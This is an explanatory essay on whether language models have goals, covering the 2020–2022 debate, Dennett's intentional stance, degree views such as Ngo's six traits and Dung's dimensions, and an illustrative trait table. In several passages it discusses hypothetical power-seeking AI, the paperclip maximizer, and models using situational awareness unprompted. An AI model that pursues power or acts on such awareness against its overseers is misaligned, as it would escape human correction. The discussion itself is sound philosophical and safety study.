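# Do language models have goals? The intentional stance and degree views

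## The dispute of 2020–2022 over whether text predictors have goals

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Between 2020 and 2022, as language models became much more capable, AI safety researchers and philosophers argued over whether the models could have goals. Many older arguments about dangerous AI concerned machines that pursue goals. Engineers had trained language models only to predict text, so it was unclear whether those arguments applied to them.

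### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A simple program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page.

Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, over a huge body of mostly human writing, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the loss is

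L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nothing else enters the sum: a true sentence and a false one count alike if they were equally predictable.

A base model is a network that has had only this training. It continues text. Given an exam question, it may write the answer or the next question, since either is a plausible continuation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes early base models as having no explicit interface for following instructions.

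OpenAI described GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) got it to perform tasks without changing its weights. They gave it an instruction or worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. GPT-3 translated, did three-digit arithmetic and correctly answered 71.2 percent of the questions in a trivia test. That score matched or beat those of systems that were specially trained for the test and, like GPT-3, worked without reference texts. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words, and any earlier text had no effect on its output.

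Further training turns a base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a three-step method. First, people wrote good responses to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. People then compared pairs of the model's outputs, and a second network learned to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusted the language model toward outputs that the second network scored highly. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 but different weights.

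An agent also needs software that lets the model's text have effects. For the measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organization METR, evaluators combine a model with a "scaffold". The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes systems of this type that store their goals as plain-language sentences, so people can identify a system's goal by reading it. Whether the network that processes the sentence has that goal, or any goal, is a separate question.

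### Tools, agents and GPT-3

Writers on AI safety had long contrasted tools with agents. A tool, such as a calculator or a program that displays a route, gives an answer and stops, while an agent chooses actions for what they will bring about and tries another if one fails. Much of the case for worrying about advanced AI rested on agents. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with nearly any goal, so a capable agent with a badly chosen goal could do enormous damage without anyone intending it. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that converts everything within reach into paperclips. Tools raise the more ordinary worry of who uses them and for what.

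GPT-3 fit neither description well. It took in text and produced text, and no line of its code specified a goal. Yet it had a breadth that many people had associated with agents, and it could write in the voice of someone who wanted things. Opinion split at once. MIT Technology Review's headline, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, included both reactions, and Annette Zimmermann gathered responses from nine philosophers in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. The essay *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer* expressed the hope that a model able to simulate human writing this well might also simulate human common sense and ethical judgment, so that nobody would need to write down a perfect ethics before building powerful AI.

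When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they noted as a limitation of their method that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. They suggested reinforcement learning as one way forward, and OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT two years later.

### The two sides

People who denied that text predictors have goals argued from what the models do. In the forum thread *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*, started when GPT-3 was new, the opening post listed terms from AI safety research (goals, utility functions, deception, escape from confinement) and said that nothing in GPT-3 corresponded to them. It argued that anyone who described the model in those terms would first have to show that they applied. Another participant offered a deliberately silly parallel, a warning that graphing calculators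 are safe only because they are too stupid to see that murdering their owners would serve their goal of multiplying numbers. A better calculator would be no more dangerous, because calculators have no such goal. By the same reasoning, a larger GPT would only produce text that was less surprising to find on the internet, and the danger would come from misuse or from what people built with it. *Building AGI Using Language Models* compared GPT-3 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo and Deep Blue, which were impressive in one domain, and added that GPT-3 had no memory of past interactions and could not follow goals.

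The opposing side did not have to claim that GPT-3 already had goals. One reply in *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT* pointed out that engineers wrote the calculator's program and know what is in it, whereas with GPT-3 they knew only that training had reinforced correct predictions. Models with different inner workings could predict the training text equally well but behave differently on new text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, proposed a mechanism. Some of the training text comes from people using language to get something, as in persuasion, and predicting it well may require a general capacity to reason and argue, which a suitable context could then bring out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later argued more bluntly that because humans are agents with goals, a system that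 imitates humans is imitating agents with goals. Others took the same observation to mean that any goals belong to characters the model simulates. People could also build an agent on purpose. *Building AGI Using Language Models* expressed doubts about GPT-3 itself but proposed using the model's knowledge of the world as a component of a "proto-AGI", a first step toward artificial general intelligence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* also described the Decision Transformer, a sequence predictor trained on records of behavior that each began with a score. When prompted with a high score, it generates behavior that earns a high score.

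Neither argument is conclusive. The calculator parallel is persuasive because people understand how calculators work, but nobody understood GPT-3 that well. Still, not knowing how a network works only leaves open the possibility that it has goals. The participant who made the reply was fairly confident that bigger models would contain a very good model of the world, but "rather uncertain" that they would show goal-directed behavior. Even if the two sides had agreed about every sentence GPT-3 had written, they could still have disagreed about whether it had goals or would develop them.

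### What training rewards and what the system pursues

Some of the confusion came from the word "goal". People said that GPT-3's goal was to predict the next token, which is true of its training objective, the quantity that training minimized. A goal of the system's own would be something the trained network steers toward when it runs. The two can differ, just as many people use contraception even though evolution selected humans for leaving descendants.

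The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Janus Simulators*, published after the release of ChatGPT, compares GPT with a person trying to predict a text about a manuscript at Oxford. To predict it as accurately as possible, the person might telephone the librarian and ask what the manuscript contained. GPT would not do this, although it could probably explain how to make such a call. The comparison is imperfect because a bare text predictor has no telephone. Still, this kind of training never rewarded a model for changing the world to make a text easier to predict, since the texts already existed. That is a decent reason to doubt that accurate prediction is the model's own goal, though it leaves open whether the model picked up some other goal from the people whose writing it learned to continue.

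*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes a model trained on every document in its corpus, accurate or not, whose users want only true or helpful text. Such a model can do what its training rewarded and still disappoint its users, so their disappointment doesn't show whether it has a goal that conflicts with theirs.

A third reply to the dispute grew out of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on the stances from which one can predict a system. It holds that a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it predicts its behavior better than other descriptions do. Having a goal is then a matter of degree, perhaps on several scales at once (the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed six traits). One can find out whether a text predictor has a goal by attributing the goal to it and testing how well that predicts its behavior.

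### A buyer who wants a low price

Suppose someone gives a language model a prompt describing a buyer who wants a used bicycle for as little money as possible. A person types the seller's lines, and the model writes the buyer's. The seller asks for $400. The buyer offers $220, complains about the tires, and raises the offer ten dollars at a time.

"It wants a low price" is a goal attribution, a description of a system as having a goal, used to predict or explain what the system does. So far it works well, but a rival description mentions no goals. On this description, the model is continuing the transcript the way written scenes of haggling usually continue. Buyers in such scenes open low and raise their offers gradually, so the two descriptions predict much the same lines.

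The two explanations predict different behavior when the seller changes tactics. The seller might announce that another customer is coming at five o'clock, offer to include a $15 lock if the buyer pays full price, or stop haggling and talk about unpaid rent. If the goal attribution is a good one, the buyer should respond to each tactic in a way that keeps the price down, even if the tactic rarely appears in written haggling. If the model is only following the usual scene, it should give in where buyers in such scenes usually do. A single reply would be weak evidence either way, because the training text includes stubborn buyers and a system can have a goal but bargain badly. The better test is how well the goal attribution predicts replies over many changes of tactic, especially in situations unlike those that first suggested it. Success in those unfamiliar situations is called carry-over.

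There are two ways to take the prompt away. One is to delete the description of the buyer and keep the conversation. With GPT-3 this would happen in any long negotiation, because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens and the description would eventually drop out. If the buyer still held out, the cause would have to lie in the recent lines or in the weights. The other way is to start a new conversation. The essayist Gwern Branwen stressed in *GPT-3* (2020) that a prompt doesn't change the weights, only the temporary numbers that the network computes while it reads, and went so far as to call these the real model. In a new conversation the same weights could play a seller who holds out for a high price. Anything that survived would have to be more general, such as a tendency to bargain hard even when the prompt asks for a generous buyer. Whether there was a goal may therefore depend on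 whether one attributes it to the weights, the character of the buyer, or that single conversation.

GPT-3's buyer could only talk, but a present-day agent could also look up competing offers, write to a dozen sellers, keep notes and come back the next morning. In 2022, Ngo told Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that he expected systems to outdo people at tasks of five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before they could manage projects of six months or a year. METR measures something similar, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. For GPT-5 this was about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added an early measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that it could no longer use its tasks to measure lengths above 16 hours reliably. The strongest models now often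 finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

These figures measure how hard a task an agent can complete, not how long it keeps pursuing a goal, and agents usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The change still matters for the buyer, because if the scaffold stores "get the lowest price" in a file and feeds it back at every step, deleting the opening prompt no longer removes the instruction. A test of what remains without the instruction must also clear the file.

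## The view that having a goal is being predictable by one

The idea that a goal attribution is correct or incorrect depending on how well it predicts behavior comes from Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) treats beliefs and desires together because a desire alone predicts very little. For example, someone who wants a low price on a bicycle will bargain differently if they believe nobody else is interested than if they believe another customer is on the way.

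Dennett drew on two opposed views of belief. On the realist view, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can guess at and physiology could in principle settle. On the view Dennett originally called interpretationism, it is like having style, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett argued that beliefs are objective, but that one can detect them only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and confirm them only by checking how well that strategy works. Philosophers now use "interpretationism" for views like his, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts or explains its behavior well enough.

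### The three stances

Taking the physical stance means predicting a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does in a simple way when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the materials and assuming that the system will do what its makers built it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, it will no longer work as designed, and one can predict its behavior only from the physical stance. For a language model, the design stance means predicting its behavior from its training.

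The intentional stance takes more steps. One first treats the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then what desires. One then predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

Dennett gave rules for working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. For beliefs, we attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. If someone watched a gun being loaded, we assume they know it is loaded, and we would not easily accept a claim that they don't. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. For example, someone might believe a falsehood because Jones said it and they correctly believe that Jones is clever and has no reason to lie. For desires, we start with what nearly everybody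 wants, such as food, comfort and staying alive, and add whatever the person believes will lead to those things. Language makes much more specific desires possible. A diner can say that they want a two-egg mushroom omelet and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, which nobody could work out from their other behavior.

### Lecterns, thermostats and Martians

This strategy seems to work on far too many things. Dennett's example is a lectern. If we suppose that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. But we already knew that it would not move, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit that fact. Since the attribution adds no predictive power, it gives no reason to count the lectern as a believer.

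A thermostat is harder to dismiss, because people who know nothing about its wiring can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, though with very little content. The same device, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it is specific to heat. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs unaltered, and it makes more sense to say that its beliefs are about this room and this boiler. Dennett found no point at which the device suddenly becomes a real believer. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett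 from a Cautious Ally*, would have excluded thermostats by allowing talk of belief and desire only where it unifies otherwise disparate episodes.

Engineers who understand a thermostat don't need to attribute beliefs to it. Robert Nozick asked about beings intelligent enough to understand people the way engineers understand thermostats. In Dennett's version, Martians predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by calculating the motion of every particle on Wall Street, without supposing that anyone wants anything. One might conclude that, from the Martians' point of view, people have no beliefs.

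Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not notice that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. All those movements are ways of ordering the shares, and one can describe them as such only from the intentional stance. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

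### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defined "pattern" more exactly, drawing on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Listing the color of every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. On Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description. As the number of stray dots increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the full list.

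The same accounting works for goals. Suppose a chess program has 30 legal moves. Someone who knows only the rules, and treats the moves as equally likely, needs log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits to record which one it plays. Now add "it wants to win", and suppose that only three of the moves would make sense for a player who wanted that. Recording a choice among three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so the attribution saves

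log₂ 30 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits

per move, or about 130 bits over a game in which the program moves 40 times. The numbers are only an illustration, but they fit Dennett's remark that the stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves.

Programs also play moves that make no sense. If this one does so a tenth of the time, the predictor can allow for it by spreading a probability of one tenth evenly over the other 27 moves. The saving then falls to about 2.5 bits per move, which is still a lot for a four-word description, even counting the work of finding the sensible moves.

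The program's code could predict every move exactly, but it is much longer and takes more calculation to use. Dennett thought people make this kind of trade all the time. He imagined two gamblers betting on the same data, one with a crude pattern that often fails and the other a complicated pattern that seldom does. Both can get rich, so neither pattern is an illusion.

His most elaborate example is a chess player inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer from around ten trillion of these cells and have it play chess. Nothing in this world is hidden, and the rule predicts every cell perfectly. Yet an observer who realizes that the pattern of cells is playing chess can predict what it will do next by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds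 of thousands of steps. Similarly, anyone who has a language model's weights can compute the probability of each next token exactly, but there could still be a much shorter description that predicts the model's output nearly as well.

Two such descriptions can also conflict. Dennett imagined that Brown and Jones hold different views of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. They mostly make the same predictions. When they disagree, for example over whether she will order steak or lobster, each is sometimes right, and their errors follow no pattern that either could use to improve. Dennett accepted that there might be no further fact about which set of beliefs and desires is really hers.

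### Why Dennett is not a behaviorist

Dennett's test concerns behavior, but he was not a behaviorist. A follower of the psychologist B. F. Skinner would say that "she wants ice cream" is shorthand for a history in which eating ice cream rewarded her and so made her more likely to seek it out. Dennett replied that even if this were true, it would reveal very little about how her internal machinery produces the behavior, which he thought was a real question. He also held that beliefs affect what happens. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because of what people come to believe when they read it.

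Some discussions of language models explain an output in a way similar to the Skinnerian account, by saying that training made it likely. This is true of most of what a model writes, but by itself it doesn't predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

Dennett also did not require a system to contain an inner representation of each belief. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs had to be sentence-like structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". Dennett expected some loose version of this to prove correct, because he could not see how else a finite brain could cope with so many situations. But he distinguished the hypothesis that talk of beliefs and desires captures a real pattern in what people do from the hypothesis that a matching pattern inside the brain produces it. A person can doubt the second hypothesis and still accept the first. Dennett would first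 find a system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts, and only then interpret some of its internal states as representations, because of the part they play in regulating that behavior.

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted in 2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich retold an example of Dennett's in which two robots, Ruth and Sally, act as a woman named Mary does. Ruth's program closely models what goes on in Mary, while Sally's produces the same actions through different computations. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires.

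### Stich's objection: people are not that rational

The stance predicts what a rational agent would do, but people often do something else. Stich gave the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over two cents too little in change. The customer assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is out to steal two cents. An astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may have made a mistake in a calculation, or forgotten about an asteroid that he could see through the window. These ordinary explanations mention beliefs, but a theory of perfectly rational agents cannot include them, because a perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Desires raise a similar problem, since a man may buy a chocolate bar even though he knows that it will give him a week of painful hives.

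Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. The "hard line" is that when someone is irrational, intentional description no longer works and we must use the design stance instead. That may be right about severe delusion, but it is wrong about the lemonade stand. Dennett also suggested that evolution favors creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich answered that evolution favors useful beliefs. An animal that gets sick once and then avoids everything resembling that food may have many false beliefs about what is poisonous and still do very well. The evolutionary argument would not apply to base models anyway, since their training did not favor true text over false.

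The "soft line" allows for imperfect agents. In *True Believers*, Dennett wrote that one starts from perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". He had earlier been uneasy about this, comparing a theory that permits a fixed amount of error to a rule of chess that permits a fixed number of illegal moves. Later he granted that people constantly correct their predictions using what they have learned about others' mistakes, but insisted that this knowledge rests on a framework of rationality. Stich much preferred the soft line and thought it did not need the framework. In his view, people measure others against themselves, which is why familiar mistakes are easier to describe than bizarre ones.

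The idea of compression gives Dennett a stronger reply than either line. "He forgets to carry when he adds" makes the description of the boy only slightly longer, and the addition is justified if it correctly predicts many of his wrong answers. Adding a separate excuse for every mistake is not justified, for the same reason that a picture with too many stray dots has no pattern. This matters for language models because many of their mistakes are unlike human ones. It would be hard to say what a system with such strange failings believes or wants by Stich's standard, but by Dennett's the strangeness does not matter as long as the failings are regular enough to describe briefly.

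Another of Stich's arguments is harder to answer. Dennett admitted that discovering someone was a puppet controlled remotely by Martians would undermine our view of that person as a believer. Stich asked why it should, since the puppet would be as predictable as before. If people would refuse to call it a believer, they must care about what produces the behavior as well as how predictable it is. One could reply that the beliefs and desires are real but belong to the Martians. That reply keeps the predictive test but raises the question of whether the test applies to the puppet or to the Martians.

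### GPT-N with the right prompt

The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* brought Dennett's position into the dispute about text predictors in 2021. It supposes that GPT-N, an imagined later model in the GPT series, behaves very much like an agent when given the right prompt. A design account would explain this behavior by saying that the model learned to predict likely continuations of a huge body of internet text, while a mechanistic account would describe the workings of its neurons and circuits. The post concludes that if people cannot understand the behavior in either way, then GPT-N with that prompt "really is an agent".

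According to the post, the useful question is how much sense it makes to treat such a system as an agent, given the available information, and it is a confusion to keep asking whether the system really is one. This view would settle much of the dispute of 2020–2022. Anyone who agrees that attributing goals to GPT-N predicts its behavior better than anything else does, but still denies that it has goals, would have to explain what more is required.

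As stated, though, the argument makes agency depend on what people have failed to understand. The post even says that a system stops looking like an agent once somebody understands its mechanics perfectly. Dennett rejected that conclusion because he thought it intolerable that something could be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one. His imagined Martians understand human mechanics perfectly and still miss the pattern in human behavior. A footnote in the post is closer to his view, since it treats how well a description compresses the observations as an objective matter of information theory. On that version, GPT-N would still have goals even if we had a complete account of its circuits, provided that the goal attribution was far shorter than that account and nearly as accurate.

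The design account is the more serious rival to the goal attribution. For the bicycle buyer, the two are about equally short and predict much the same lines. While this holds, GPT-N's behavior does not meet the post's own condition.

Dennett's method is also hard to use for attributing desires to an AI. With people, one can start from survival, food and comfort, but the post notes that nobody can assume an AI wants these things. Without some desires to start from, one cannot tell which truths matter to the system, and so which beliefs to attribute to it. What a model writes about its own wants is weaker evidence than what a person says. A diner's order is good evidence of what the diner wants partly because the diner usually goes on to eat the food, whereas a language model can write the same order because its training text contains many like it.

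### Models that coin names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reached a similar position by a different route. They started with bibliotechnism, their name for the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. If it is correct, a model's text can have meaning only as a photocopy does, because a person meant something by the original. They argued that even new sentences can get their meaning this way. The words keep the meanings they had in the training text, and the model arranges them intelligibly because that text was intelligible, whereas a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

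The problem is to explain how a name that a model invents can refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Yet if the model did as it was told, nobody in its training text had used the name for him, so there was no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald also described a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so that even the things named are new. On a standard theory of names, whoever introduces a name must intend to refer to something by it, so attributing such intentions to the model would solve the problem.

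Perhaps the intentions belong to people. Lederman and Mahowald considered four candidates:

- The people who rated outputs during training. But models without that training could probably do the task well enough too.
- The model's builders. But one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first could produce meaningful names.
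- The person who wrote the prompt. But a random process could produce the same prompt by chance.
- The reader. They thought this the most promising answer, but it lets in too much. If a frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, and the croak would still not be a word.

Other philosophers disagree with them at an earlier step in the argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but they find it implausible that models have them and conclude that the outputs are meaningless. Steffen Koch, whose view Wheeler (2025) describes in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, holds that names in a model's output refer through chains of communication running back to the people who wrote the training text. That would explain how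 a model can refer to Shakespeare, but it is less clear how it would account for the name Marion Starlight.

Lederman and Mahowald claimed only that new names provide some evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions. The intention here is also modest, since it only has to last for a few paragraphs about Robespierre, while people who worried about text predictors had more lasting goals in mind. Still, attributing this intention to the model lets us make predictions we can check. If the model intends to refer to Robespierre, its answers to further questions should describe Starlight as a lawyer from Arras.

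### How good the prediction has to be

For Lederman and Mahowald, an attribution explains behavior well if it has a good enough combination of accuracy, power and ease of use. It has power if it yields predictions in a wide range of independently specified circumstances, and it is easy to use if those predictions are easy to derive. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but has no power, because we have no way to tell when the apple will want to fall. We can use "She wants coffee" to predict that she will turn down a fourth cup today and accept one tomorrow. ELIZA was an early chatbot that worked from stored responses. Treating it as a lookup table predicts its behavior, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it does, so someone who spent an hour with it and became sure that it had beliefs would be wrong.

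They thought that current models did better than ELIZA. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history will add that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation based on the model's weights would be correct but unwieldy, whereas "it believes that Lu is a professor of French history" is easy to use. If the model invents the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Radically inconsistent answers about Lu would count against attributing this belief to the model, and the same inconsistency on every topic would mean that the model had no beliefs.

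The example is less decisive than it looks, because we can predict most of the same answers without using either the belief or the weights. The generalization "Descriptions of professors usually mention office hours" is just as easy to use. To find evidence that favors the belief, we need questions for which ordinary descriptions of professors suggest one answer and this model's earlier statements about Lu suggest another.

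In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also gave a criterion based on sufficiently good prediction. This leaves open how good the prediction must be. Lederman and Mahowald allowed that the threshold may depend on how an attribution compares with the alternatives. If so, a model could lose its beliefs because a better alternative attribution became available, even though its behavior had stayed the same.

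David Chalmers applies the same kind of test but leaves open whether it detects real desires. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers 2025) describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-desires something if, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, its behavior counts as desiring that thing. An interpretationist would call this a desire, but Chalmers offers it only as the definition of a new term. Someone who denies that language models want anything can therefore agree that a coding assistant quasi-desires a program that passes its tests, and can use this to predict what the assistant will do.

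The prefix "quasi-" avoids a dispute over words, but a model has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire only if its behavior can be interpreted that way. Chalmers thinks today's models behave consistently enough to have a fairly extensive core of quasi-beliefs, with gaps where their behavior is erratic. If a model bargained hard with one seller and paid the next one's asking price, for no reason anyone could find, it would have no quasi-desire for a low price, even if it wrote that it wanted one.

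## The view that goal-directedness comes in degrees

When people say that goal-directedness comes in degrees, they may mean that a goal attribution can fit a system's behavior more or less well. For example, "it wants to win" fits a chess program less well if the program occasionally plays a senseless move. Or they may mean that a system can have more or less of the traits that make up goal pursuit, such as planning ahead or dropping a plan that has stopped working.

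A system's behavior can closely fit a goal even if the system lacks traits of goal-directedness such as planning, and a system with those traits can fit any single goal poorly. A good thermostat behaves almost exactly as if it wants the room at 20 degrees, yet it plans nothing. A woman torn between finishing a doctorate and joining her brother's restaurant plans years ahead, but her week would be hard to predict from any single goal.

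*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because every measure depends on prior assumptions about what goals and agents are. On this view, a score indicates only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. Dennett could accept much of this. Once someone has chosen the model, its fit is as objective as the number of bits a description saves, and researchers have devised several numerical measures of it. An account based on traits has a different weakness, in that someone must choose the traits.

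### Ngo's six traits

Richard Ngo published his list in September 2020, four months after OpenAI described GPT-3. He wanted to know which systems the old argument about power applied to. He pointed out that the usefulness of power makes an agent dangerous only if its goals are large enough to benefit and it pursues them even when the results are extreme. He doubted that Dennett's stance could help with a system whose likely goals nobody knew, so he described the thinking that goal pursuit involves:

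- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world. A model trained on abstract, third-person data might know a great deal about the world but leave itself and its outputs out of the picture.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system might only consider plans for solving one subproblem after another.
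- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only in part, since they also follow rules.
- Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice.
- Coherence: the whole system works toward the one plan it judges best. Someone who sets an alarm for a morning run and then switches it off is short of this trait.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change. Where many AI systems plan together, a single one might be able to carry out a plan but not to rethink it.

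Ngo treated each trait as a spectrum and called the list a good starting point rather than a complete definition. He thought a calculator probably has none of the traits, while most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. The list doesn't specify the goal, so an AI with all six traits and the goal of remaining subordinate to people might never try to gain power.

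Scale is the hardest trait to define, because it depends on how a system thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself. Ngo later gave the example of a person who wants a coffee and could order ten, to make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives. Some people would decide against this because of the expense, but most would never think of it, because to them "get a coffee" does not mean "maximize the probability that I have coffee". Ngo saw no reason an AI could not hold all its goals in this limited way.

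He could imagine language models improving, through unsupervised and supervised training, until they could answer questions that no human can, while still having none of the six traits. He compared them to the human visual system, which is very useful but isn't very goal-directed in its own right. In his view the traits are abilities that training has to select for, and they do not simply appear as a system becomes more intelligent.

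Ngo also gave reasons to expect the opposite. Training in a rich, open-ended environment rewards systems that think about the long-term effects of their actions, and companies will want systems that can work out on their own how to do a broad task. Developers have since added reinforcement learning and connected models to tools, so the abilities of present-day agents don't test Ngo's remark, which was about models that had neither.

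One of the traits, situational awareness, has since been partly measured. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes it as the skill of recognizing which knowledge bears on oneself and one's circumstances and using it to choose actions, and places it on a spectrum from basic to advanced. Earlier researchers had asked models about their own architecture and training, with inconclusive results. In a later revision of the paper, Ngo and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-4 answered 85 percent of these questions correctly. They were mainly worried about models using such knowledge unasked, which is harder than answering questions about it.

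### Dung's dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposed five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. The goal-directedness dimension considers both how well a goal-based description fits a system and what traits the system has. A system is minimally goal-directed if it passes Dennett's predictive test. All living things pass, including bacteria, which reliably avoid harmful stimuli.

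A system with a high level of goal-directedness must also represent how valuable an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it, and combine the two when it chooses. Psychologists test for this by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unpleasant. The rat stops pressing if it was doing so to get the food, but not if it was pressing out of habit.

Dung defines autonomy as a system's ability to act without someone starting it and, at higher levels, to rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person's help. Planning concerns how far ahead a system can make decisions that depend on one another. Intentionality means acting for reasons, and Dung thinks a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons.

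Unlike Ngo's traits, autonomy and efficacy depend heavily on a system's situation. Dung says that ChatGPT acts only when someone prompts it, and that a language model which only produces text needs a person to act on that text. If an engineer connects the same weights to a timer and a command line, both scores rise even though the network hasn't changed. Dung accepts that low efficacy also diminishes the agency of people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes but score high on the other four dimensions. That is reasonable if the scores measure what someone can get done, but they would be a poor measure of how much someone wants or how well they plan.

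Dung's use of the minimal test is also questionable. He says that the best way to predict the behavior of a sufficiently complex base model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But he denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it doesn't continually seek out or maintain any state. It is hard to see why the base model is different. It doesn't seek out predictable text, and we can make the same predictions about it from the fact that engineers trained it to predict text, without mentioning a goal.

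Lists drawn up for regulators include other traits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, keep autonomy and efficacy but add the complexity of a system's goals and its generality, or the range of things it can do. They use these four traits to profile AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car. How much a system looks like an agent depends on the list. AlphaGo, for example, plans extremely well but can only play Go, so it looks much more like an agent on a list that omits generality.

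### A navigator, GPT-3 and a coding agent

The table applies Ngo's traits to three systems, with scores from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The scores are an illustration, not measurements.

| Trait | GPS navigator | GPT-3 | Present-day coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Consequentialism | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Scale | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Coherence | 3 | 1 | 2 |
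| Flexibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

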